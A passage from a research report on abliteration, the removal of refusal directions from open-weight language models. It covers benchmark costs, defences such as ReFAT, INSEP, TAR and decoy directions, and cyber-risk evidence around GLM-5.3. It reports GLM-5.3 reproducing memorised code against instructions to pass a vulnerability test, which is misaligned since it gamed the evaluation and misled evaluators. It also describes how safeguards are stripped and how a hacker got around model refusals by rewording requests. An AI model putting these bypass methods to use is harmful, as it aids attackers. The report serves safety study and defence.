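Heretic's average loss of 7.8 points in mathematics comes mostly from Yi-1.5-9B, which lost 18.8. On MMLU and a test of common sense, every tool's average loss was below one point. Young suggests that mathematics scores fall most either because a small error early in a calculation carries through to the later steps, or because mathematical reasoning and refusal use some of the same parts of the model.

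Young's comparison is of limited use for choosing a tool because it reports refusal rates only for Heretic. After Heretic's edits, eight models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful prompts, with refusals identified by matching responses against a list of phrases. The other tools may have done less damage because they removed fewer refusals. Each result also comes from a single run, and Heretic has changed considerably since.

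Standard tests do not cover everything an edit might change. Young's 2026 paper cites a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had not triggered refusals before the edit. It cites another in which models still had a bias about Taiwan after their refusals were removed, and that bias depended on the Chinese script used.

### Poor technique or the price of removal?

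Technique matters, since one tool lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.8 points and another didn't lower it at all. It is harder to tell whether even the most careful edit would cause some loss. Such a loss is most likely to appear on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. Neither of Young's studies included it.

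Arditi and colleagues found that their edit consistently reduced TruthfulQA scores. In the largest model from each of five families, the loss ranged from 1.0 points (Llama 2 70B) to 3.5 (Yi 34B). The same models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a set of school science questions changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points, with no clear direction.

A 2026 experiment compared the original Qwen3.5-27B with two edited copies to try to separate the effect of poor technique from that of removal itself. The first was a public copy with more than 200,000 downloads, whose maker had taken a single direction from a fixed point in the model and called the method crude. The experimenter made the second using Arditi and colleagues' full procedure for choosing among candidate directions. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the highest probability to the one true answer, and MC2 is the share of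 probability it gives to true answers when there are several.

| Copy of Qwen3.5-27B | MC1 | MC2 | Refusals on 39 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.27% | 58.36% | 35 |
| Crude edit | 34.52% | 51.34% | 7 |
| Careful edit | 35.25% | 52.20% | 0 |

MC2 fell by 7.02 points with the crude edit and 6.16 with the careful one, so better technique recovered only about an eighth of the loss. The experimenter had predicted about three quarters. Technique made more difference to refusals, but that test used only 39 prompts and counted refusals with a phrase list, and only a sample of the replies was read in full.

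This is good evidence that choosing the direction more carefully does not help much on this model. It is weaker evidence that the loss is unavoidable, because both copies came from variants of the same method. The comparison did not include an edit that leaves the average harmless prompt unchanged, or one that fits each matrix separately as ARA does. The experiment also does not explain why Qwen3.5-27B lost so much more than the 1.4 points that Arditi and colleagues measured for the older Qwen 72B.

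The meaning of a lower TruthfulQA score is also disputed. The benchmark's questions cover misinformation, conspiracies and stereotypes, and Arditi and colleagues point out that these are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning that removes refusals also lowers the score. On this view, the edit leaves the model's knowledge intact but removes a general caution that also kept it from repeating popular falsehoods. The steady MMLU scores support this interpretation.

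The objection changes the explanation more than the practical result. An edited model is somewhat more likely to repeat a health myth when asked about it, whether it has lost the fact or only the tendency to avoid repeating falsehoods. The evidence so far suggests that large losses in mathematics or programming come from particular edits and can be avoided, but that any removal of refusals by this method may lower scores on questions like these by a few points.

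### More willing or more capable?

A model that refuses a task and a model that can't do it both score zero, so removing refusals can look like adding ability. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) distinguished refusal from inability using three Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes. They asked each model to add SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker tamper with database queries, to 70 pieces of secure Python code. Researchers need such examples to train programs that detect flaws. Three code scanners checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the scanners flagged.

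In each cell, the first figure is for longer web applications and the second for short snippets.

| Model | Refused, original | Refused, edited | Succeeded, original | Succeeded, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0%, 7% | 2%, 0% | 32%, 50% | 25%, 48% |
| 7 billion | 73%, 5% | 0%, 0% | 22%, 94% | 90%, 89% |
| 14 billion | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 88%, 97% |

The largest model appeared unable to do the task until the edit removed its refusals. The smallest had rarely refused before the edit and did no better after it. It often copied the secure code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the function. The 7-billion-parameter model is the most informative case. On the longer programs, it succeeded in about 81% of the attempts it did not refuse before the edit and in 90% of all attempts afterward, which is roughly what one would expect if the edit only stopped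 it from refusing.

Carleo and colleagues measured KL divergences of 1.4 to 1.6 for the edited models, far above Young's limit of 0.1, but at least 93% of the models' replies were still valid Python. They did not test whether the programs still worked. The experiment covers one model family and one textbook flaw, which a model can introduce by changing a line or two. On a task that needs planning over many steps, a 14-billion-parameter model might fail as often as the smallest one did here.

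In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) tested smaller models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on defensive security work such as repairing vulnerable code. They removed a refusal direction while the models were running, without changing the weights. The average security score rose only from 46% to 50%, while unsafe compliance rose from 10% to 47%. The original models had refused just 17% of the security tasks, so removing refusals could help with few of them. Removing a random direction instead raised the score to 47% and left unsafe compliance at 10%. The edit therefore mostly changed what the models were willing to do.

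Training had a much larger effect on skill. LoRA adapters trained on 240 examples of security work raised the average score to 87%, with unsafe compliance at 13%. The difference between 46% and 50% is too small to interpret. David and Gervais used only 30 security tasks and 10 misuse requests per model, and in their smaller pilot, removing the direction had lowered the security scores of the same three models.

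Neither experiment tested the abilities that would matter most in a dangerous model, and public evidence on those is scarce. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides programs for removing a model's safeguards and measuring what it can then do, but its developers held back some test data because publishing them could be hazardous. Their standard set-up also could not remove the safeguards from Llama 405B on eight data-centre GPUs. OpenAI, using far more computing power, also found little skill hidden behind refusals in its security tests of gpt-oss.

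## Defences against the removal of refusals

A developer who releases open weights can defend them only before release. Afterwards, anyone who wants to remove the refusals has the weights and unlimited time to try different edits, and one person who succeeds can share the edited copy with everyone else. Most defences change the weights so that attempts to remove refusals fail or damage the model. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it even without refusals.

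### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Abliteration removes the refusal direction $\hat r$ from a finished model. A developer can remove it during training instead and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version of this ReFAT. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, it minimises

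$$-\,p\,\ln P_\theta(y\mid x,\ \hat r\text{ removed})-(1-p)\,\ln P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability of removing the direction in a given training step. Training on ordinary conversations at the same time keeps the model useful. The direction moves as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four steps. Before this training, removing the direction from Llama-3-8B while it ran produced harmful answers to 53.3% of requests. Afterwards the figure was 10.4%. For Gemma 7B it fell from 92.8% to 18.8%, and MMLU scores changed by less than a point.

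*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, DeepRefusal. During training, it removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and starts some replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer so that the model learns to stop partway through one. After this training, removing the direction succeeded on 0.2% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, down from 92.5%, but it still succeeded on 36.9% of those to Llama 2 7B.

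Stronger training also made the model refuse more harmless questions. In one experiment on Llama 3, raising the probability of removal from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the attack's success rate from 79.7% to 3.3%, but refusals of harmless questions that sounded risky rose from 22.0% to 28.5%. At a probability of 1, the model refused 49.5% of them.

DeepRefusal computes the refusal direction once, before training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it during training, as ReFAT does, the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with ReFAT's own results and suggests that small differences in the training method matter a great deal.

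*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which edits a copy of the model during training and makes harmful answers less probable in that copy. On Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless instructions from 0% to 11%.

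### Spreading a refusal over a longer reply

Most chat models refuse in a few stock words at the start of a reply. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this habit concentrates the signal for refusal in one direction. They trained three small models to give "extended refusals" instead, in which the model gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request and then explains why. If asked how to fake the sender of an email, for example, the model first explains what email spoofing is. The training data contained 4,289 such refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

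The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused after abliteration.

| Model | Ordinary refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20.7 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 |

Abliteration also did more damage to the models with extended refusals. The Llama model's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of its replies were no longer coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues think this happened because refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities. The damage would deter some attackers, but it also makes the refusal figures harder to interpret, because the judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and a garbled reply is usually safe. The researchers tested only one form of abliteration.

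### Hiding the direction or planting a false one

Other defences leave refusals as they are and interfere with the attacker's measurements. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits the matrices that write to the residual stream to replace the refusal signal with random vectors, or aliases. It also corrects the matrices that read from the stream, so that later layers respond to the aliases as they did to the original signal. The gains were small. After abliteration, the refusal score was 2.2 points higher than without the defence on Llama-3-8B and 14.7 points higher on Gemma-2-9B. The defence also reduced Gemma's abilities more than Llama's.

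Disguising the direction with a linear transformation does not work well, for a simple reason. If a defence multiplies every activation by a matrix $A$, the difference between the two averages becomes

$$A\mu_{\text{harmful}}-A\mu_{\text{harmless}}=A\,(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Some defences reroute or transform the refusal signal. This moves the refusal direction, but it is as easy to measure in the released model as it was in the original. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) reports attack success rates of 68% to 92% against three defences of this kind.

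The paper's own method adds a strong false signal, or decoy, through the non-linear part of the feed-forward networks, so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves the refusals in place. The decoys have to be optimised; random ones lowered the attack's success on Llama-3-8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Optimised decoys cut the success of an attack with Heretic from 88.7% to 18%, according to Young.

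*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence that adds two small components to a model. One distorts the residual stream at the layer where an attacker is likely to measure it, and the other undoes the distortion in the next layer. With both in place, the lowest refusal rate that Heretic could reach within a KL divergence of 0.10 rose from 16.25% to 71.75%, averaged over four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. According to the paper, the defence is still weak against some ways of estimating the refusal direction.

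Young also mentions a defence that lets an attacker remove the refusals but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. Someone with a legitimate reason to ask would get the same false answers.

### INSEP: making harmful and harmless prompts hard to separate

Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase tried to shrink the difference that the attacker measures. Their method, INSEP (November 2026), trains the model to lower the separability $d$ introduced earlier, which is the squared gap between the two groups' average components along $\hat r$, divided by the sum of the groups' variances along $\hat r$. Scaling down all the activations equally would not lower $d$, because the squared gap and the variances would shrink by the same factor.

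A model that treated every prompt alike would have a separability of zero and be useless, so the training loss has three more terms:

$$L=\lambda_d\,\frac{d}{d_0}+\lambda_r R+\lambda_c C+\lambda_p P$$

The first term compares the separability $d$, averaged over layers, with its value before training, $d_0$. $R$ preserves the model's refusals, and $C$ preserves its answers to harmless prompts. $P$ trains the model to refuse even when its reply already begins with an agreement such as "Sure". The weights $\lambda$ balance the terms. At each step the program recomputes $\hat r$, takes 128 prompts of each kind and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. Training changes only a LoRA adapter.

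In Llama-3.2-1B before training, a random harmful prompt had a larger component along $\hat r$ than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. The model could still distinguish the prompts, since another direction separated them 99.9% of the time. But removing that direction produced hardly any harmful answers, so it probably represents the subject of a prompt rather than the decision to refuse.

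Before this study, the papers that introduced defences against abliteration had each tested at most one attack of that family. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four attacks edited the weights, and the fifth started the model's reply for it. Besides INSEP, ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases, the comparison included three broader defences:

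- Circuit breakers train a model so that its internal activations go off course when it starts to produce harmful content.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches it to behave safely while an optimiser disturbs its residual stream.
- Booster is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

A classifier scored the harm of each reply from 0 to 1. The overall score also penalises damage to the model:

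$$(1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\,\text{directness},\,1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{original MMLU}}\right)$$

Directness is the share of replies that try to answer the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts refused. For Qwen2.5-7B with INSEP, the average harm was 0.075, the lowest of the three quality measures was 0.936, and MMLU had not fallen. The score was therefore (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87.

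The table gives averages over the models. The last column uses only the most harmful attack on each model.

| Defence | Harm | Score, average attack | Score, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| LAT | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
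| Refusal aliases | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

INSEP had the best average-attack score on all eight models and the best worst-attack score on seven. The table also shows that the rate of harmful replies alone is a poor measure of a defence. With LAT, Llama-3.2-1B gave almost no harmful replies, but it also refused more than 86% of harmless prompts. With refusal aliases, Gemma-2-2B rarely gave harmful answers, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question.

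The comparison may favour INSEP, since its developers designed the benchmark. One of the benchmark's attacks starts the model's reply with an agreement, and INSEP, unlike most of its competitors, trains on such replies. It still has a clear lead when that attack is excluded (0.79 against 0.54 for ART). Tuning improved the other defences, but they still trailed INSEP. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best of 100 versions of circuit breakers scored 0.76, while INSEP scored 0.86 with default settings. Outsiders cannot easily check these results, because Brugere and colleagues did not release the defended models.

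With INSEP, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, refused 22% of harmless prompts chosen to look risky. When attackers searched more widely for a direction in Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm rose to 0.33, and a version of INSEP trained against this wider search reduced it to 0.13. The largest model tested had half as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B. The attacks did not include Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which does not use a refusal direction. Young notes that defences built around estimating a direction may be less useful against such methods. The benchmark also did not include DeepRefusal, extended refusals, optimised decoys or Bait-and-Recover.

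Fine-tuning defeats INSEP almost completely. After 100 training steps on harmful data, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.72 for harm with INSEP and 0.73 with no defence. None of the other six defences did much better, and four of the seven did worse than no defence.

### Resisting fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training (TAR) treats fine-tuning as something to rehearse. At each step, the program simulates an attack $a$ that fine-tunes the current weights $\theta$ on harmful data. It then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model $a(\theta)$ still prefers refusals:

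$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_a\bigl[L_{\text{refuse}}(a(\theta))\bigr]+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The second term protects ordinary abilities.

SEAM, a "self-destructive" method, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, $g_h$, to point the opposite way from the gradient on harmless ones, $g_b$. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the loss on harmless data by about

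$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b$$

which is positive when the gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who makes the model more harmful therefore also makes it worse at everything else, at least for small steps.

Kuo and colleagues tested these and other defences on Llama-3.1-8B. For abliteration they tried 96 edits, each to a single layer, and counted a harmful request as a success if any of the 96 edited models answered it. Some of the results, as percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, were:

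| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0 | 67.0 |

Abliteration still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against the fine-tuning defences, including ones not shown here. These defences are designed for an attacker who has to teach the model something harmful, but the model has usually learned the harmful material in pretraining and only needs to stop refusing. TAR gave partial protection, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Combining TAR with ART gave the best protection against fine-tuning, though an attacker still succeeded on more than four requests in ten.

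### Why claims of durability often fail

Attackers choose their attacks after seeing the defence, which defenders can train only against the attacks they think of. If 20 different attacks each have an independent 10% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

The 96 edits show the same effect. Depending on the test set, a single edit chosen at random got harmful answers from the SEAM-trained model on 4–5% of requests, while at least one of the 96 succeeded on 73–96%. The second figure overstates the harm from any one edited copy, but it reflects the threat better than a test of one edit, because an attacker can keep trying and publish only the best result.

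Young cites work showing that small changes to an attack's settings can overturn a claim that a defence is durable. For example, in tests by Xie and colleagues, removing the refusal direction from a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers succeeded only 1.2% of the time, but a slightly different version of the attack succeeded 48.0% of the time.

The choice of AI judge can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of attack. Abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests to the TAR-trained model according to one judge, but on only 26% according to another that assessed requests from the same data set. Kuo and colleagues also report both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test of TAR on a different data set, so the exact figures for TAR may be unreliable.

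Even a defence that passes tests with several attacks and judges has survived only the attacks tried so far.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining.

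The filter has to be thorough. OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss's biology data did not measurably reduce what the model could do. An attacker with enough suitable text and computing power could presumably still teach a filtered model the missing facts eventually.

Safer pretraining data might also make refusals harder to remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained with different safety measures. The version that kept its refusals best after abliteration combined filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, adding examples of refusals and labelling harmful text. Filtering was not enough to protect refusals, and neither was rewriting, although the version with rewritten passages refused harmful prompts most often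 before abliteration.

This is weak evidence of durability, because each model received only 50 harmful prompts and the attack may have been ineffective. Agnihotri and colleagues subtracted each group's average before looking for a direction, which removes the difference between those averages that abliteration normally uses. Their edit also had no effect on Qwen3's refusals.

Filtering does not help when the missing knowledge is in the prompt, because the model can still summarise and reason about text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in context, for example by a search tool. Someone running the model at home can paste in a scientific paper or connect a collection of documents. Filtering also does little against phishing or malware, which depend on writing and programming skills that developers want their models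 to have.

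## Who uses uncensored models, what harm is known, and what rules apply

Nobody can measure how people use uncensored models, because a model running at home doesn't send its prompts to a central log. Download figures don't show what people use the models for either. Most of the evidence comes from people who describe their own work and from criminals who left traces.

### What people use them for

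Defenders have a practical reason to want fewer refusals, because a request to analyse a break-in can look much like a request to commit one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated a recent breach with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, after leading US models had declined to help. Hugging Face apparently used the ordinary version, so the case doesn't show that defenders need edited copies. Carleo and colleagues, however, needed an edited copy to write insecure code, which they wanted to use to train programs that detect flaws. Their largest model refused every request until they edited it.

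Safety researchers make uncensored models to study how refusals work and to estimate what an attacker could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists benefits of open models, including research that needs access to the weights, private hosting, and the assurance that a provider cannot change or withdraw the model.

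The demand for fiction and role-play is harder to measure. Lin and colleagues traced uncensored models to hundreds of applications that they classed as malicious, whose services included erotic role-play, child sexual abuse material and malicious code. Erotic role-play between adults is legal in many countries, so the total may include legal services. The researchers also found people on underground forums sharing ways to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to one another.

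Many users only want answers to harmless questions, and nearly all the edited models in Young's 2026 study refused fewer of these questions than the originals did.

### GLM-5.3 and its safeguards

Most of the public argument about harm in 2026 has been about GLM-5.3, which is not an uncensored model in the usual sense. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced the model in August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. The company presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports that it also acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

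On 29 September, Anthropic published a comparison with its Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had given that model only to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
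| Building a complete exploit for a known bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of a program's execution, in 100 tasks on open-source software | 4% | 6% |

The gap between the success rates of 12.2% and 13.7% on the first test could easily be chance, and so could a gap of two tasks in a hundred. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GLM-5.2 both scored zero on the second test, so GLM-5.3 does seem to have gained an ability that GLM-5.2 lacked.

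Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 in a more realistic setting. One researcher had it look for bugs in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The research group Epoch AI later got a similar result with Firefox.

Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

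The comparison with Claude is partly between a downloaded model and a hosted service, which can screen prompts and replies. Better training might have made GLM-5.3 refuse more often as released, but anyone with the weights could still have tried to remove those refusals.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that open models are dangerous, because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones. Such a finding also supports its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But on 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote.

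The security company Irregular ran the official, unedited version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it succeeded partly by reconstructing code from memory. When told not to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Such tests can overstate a model's skill, because comparing a program with its remembered original is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular saw closed models use memory in the same way, so this doesn't necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better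 in comparison with them. Memory is a less likely explanation for the browser bugs, which were unknown before the tests.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's longer test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. AISI thinks the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.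 The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a well-protected company.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Anthropic's comparison suggests a smaller gap, since GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared in April. The two estimates are compatible if GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits than at other parts of an attack.

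All these figures are for very large models, which few people can run at home, so they are a poor guide to what someone could do with an edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

### What harm has come to light

The best-documented individual case involved closed models rather than open-weight ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research learned the details from a copy of the hacker's working files. The hacker had little skill and often gave only vague instructions, and the models supplied much of what was missing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and continued.

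Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 running locally. That is plausible for routine break-ins, but nobody in this case tested it.

In early October, over a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) likewise found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October.

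A wave of critical software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, and largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for instance, harms nobody until an attacker gets people to visit the page. A rise in disclosed flaws may also mean that defenders are finding more of them, which is good if they can fix them quickly enough.

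Reported hacks also increased around that time, and Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people responding to them were strained. According to Uren, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK and three allies) had already warned in June that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated.

If AI caused the increase in hacks, Lambert's earlier point about missing evidence would be weaker, but the prediction of an acceleration rather than a disaster would not. We still wouldn't know how much open models contributed, since attackers also use closed ones, as the hacker in Uren's case did. Low cost may make open models attractive to attackers. A long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

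The lack of attacks traced to a particular open model is weak evidence that none have happened, because running a model privately leaves no provider logs to search. Investigators may see the stolen data and the malicious code without learning which model was used.

Non-consensual sexual images are a better-documented harm, but they come from image models. According to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nudes without users needing to bypass a safeguard. This is evidence about how the site moderates uploads and doesn't measure the harm from uncensored language models.

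### What removing refusals adds

A harmful request succeeds only if the model agrees to try and is able to do the task. If it refuses a share $r$ of such requests and succeeds in a share $s$ of the attempts it makes, its overall success rate is

$$(1-r)\,s$$

Suppose a model is capable of half the tasks in a harmful set but refuses 90% of them. It succeeds on 5%, and removing every refusal raises that to 50%. If it were capable of only 2% of the tasks, removing refusals would raise its success rate from 0.2% to 2%. If it never refused, its success rate would not change.

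For hacking, the leading open models are close to this last case. The unedited GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. AISI found that safeguards largely did not impede its own tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but it complied after a few repeated attempts. Most of the added risk in these tests therefore came from the release of a capable model, and an abliterated copy would have scored about the same.

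GLM-5.3 had some safeguards that Anthropic had to get past, so the refusal rate evidently depends on how a request is phrased. Comparisons of ability often deliberately exclude the effect of safeguards. When CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, it switched off the safeguards around US closed models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on, so the published scores understate the practical difference between closed and open models.

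Removing refusals matters more for models that refuse reliably. One public edit of Qwen3.8-27B cut its refusals in Young's tests from about 90% to 1.4%. The edit helps a determined user less than those figures suggest, because that user can rephrase a request or try again with the original model. It probably matters most for requests with no plausible innocent reading, such as sexual material about children, and for automated programs that a single refusal would interrupt.

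### The argument over free distribution

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann describes Heretic as a tool that removes censorship, and treats "safety alignment" as another name for censorship. On this view, a refusal is a restriction that a company has placed on software someone else owns. Vonk values local models because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them, but recognises that this also makes GLM-5.3 impossible to recall.

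Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues on security grounds that US companies should release more open weights. Saxe says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it. Saxe adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, and that AI has been able to help with scams for several years without transforming how criminals work. But Saxe concedes that removing an open model's safety training and adding specialised fine-tuning can make it more useful to an attacker than a closed one.

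Defenders benefit from their numbers and computing power only if they act in time. A small company may take months to install a fix that a browser maker wrote in a day. AISI cares about the gap between open and closed models because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do.

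Uren doubts that stronger safeguards on either kind of model would achieve much. Legitimate security testers ask for the same things as criminals, and a model can't tell them apart without knowing who is asking and why. Uren thinks governments should concentrate on better security, and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The argument is strongest for hacking, where much of the work serves both attack and defence, and weaker for requests that rarely have a legitimate purpose.

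Arditi and colleagues, whose work led to abliteration, accepted in their 2024 paper that the method made it slightly easier to remove refusals. They did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights, because cheap fine-tuning could already remove refusals, but they warned that the risk from misuse could become significant as models improved. Their judgement about releasing weights still looks right, but the warning matters more now because the models of 2024 could not do what GLM-5.3 did to a browser.

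Much of this debate is about whether to release capable models at all. Someone could support open releases and still want websites to remove edited copies. Removing them would inconvenience casual users, but anyone willing to run Heretic could make another edited copy from the original weights.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's rules rest largely on consent. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that consent covers both what users see and how content represents people. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces a clause under which clear violations of the policy or the law are subject to immediate action.

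In practice the site tolerates uncensored language models, and thousands are openly tagged "uncensored". A model that seldom refuses can help one user write a crime novel and another commit fraud. Moderators can't judge a model by looking at its weights, so they have to rely on its name, its description and any examples the uploader provides.

Hugging Face has enforced its policy unevenly, even when a model's purpose was obvious. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of image models made to produce pornographic pictures of female celebrities, with file names that made this clear. The policy forbids this, and the models were not hard to find. The company removed some of them after press investigations, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* later found many others still available,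 and most of the uploaders identified earlier still seemed to have accounts.

Removing a file from Hugging Face does not affect copies people have already downloaded. The developer may not be able to use the licence to stop modified versions from spreading either. For example, Z.ai released the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and pass on the result.

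### Paying someone else to run an edited model

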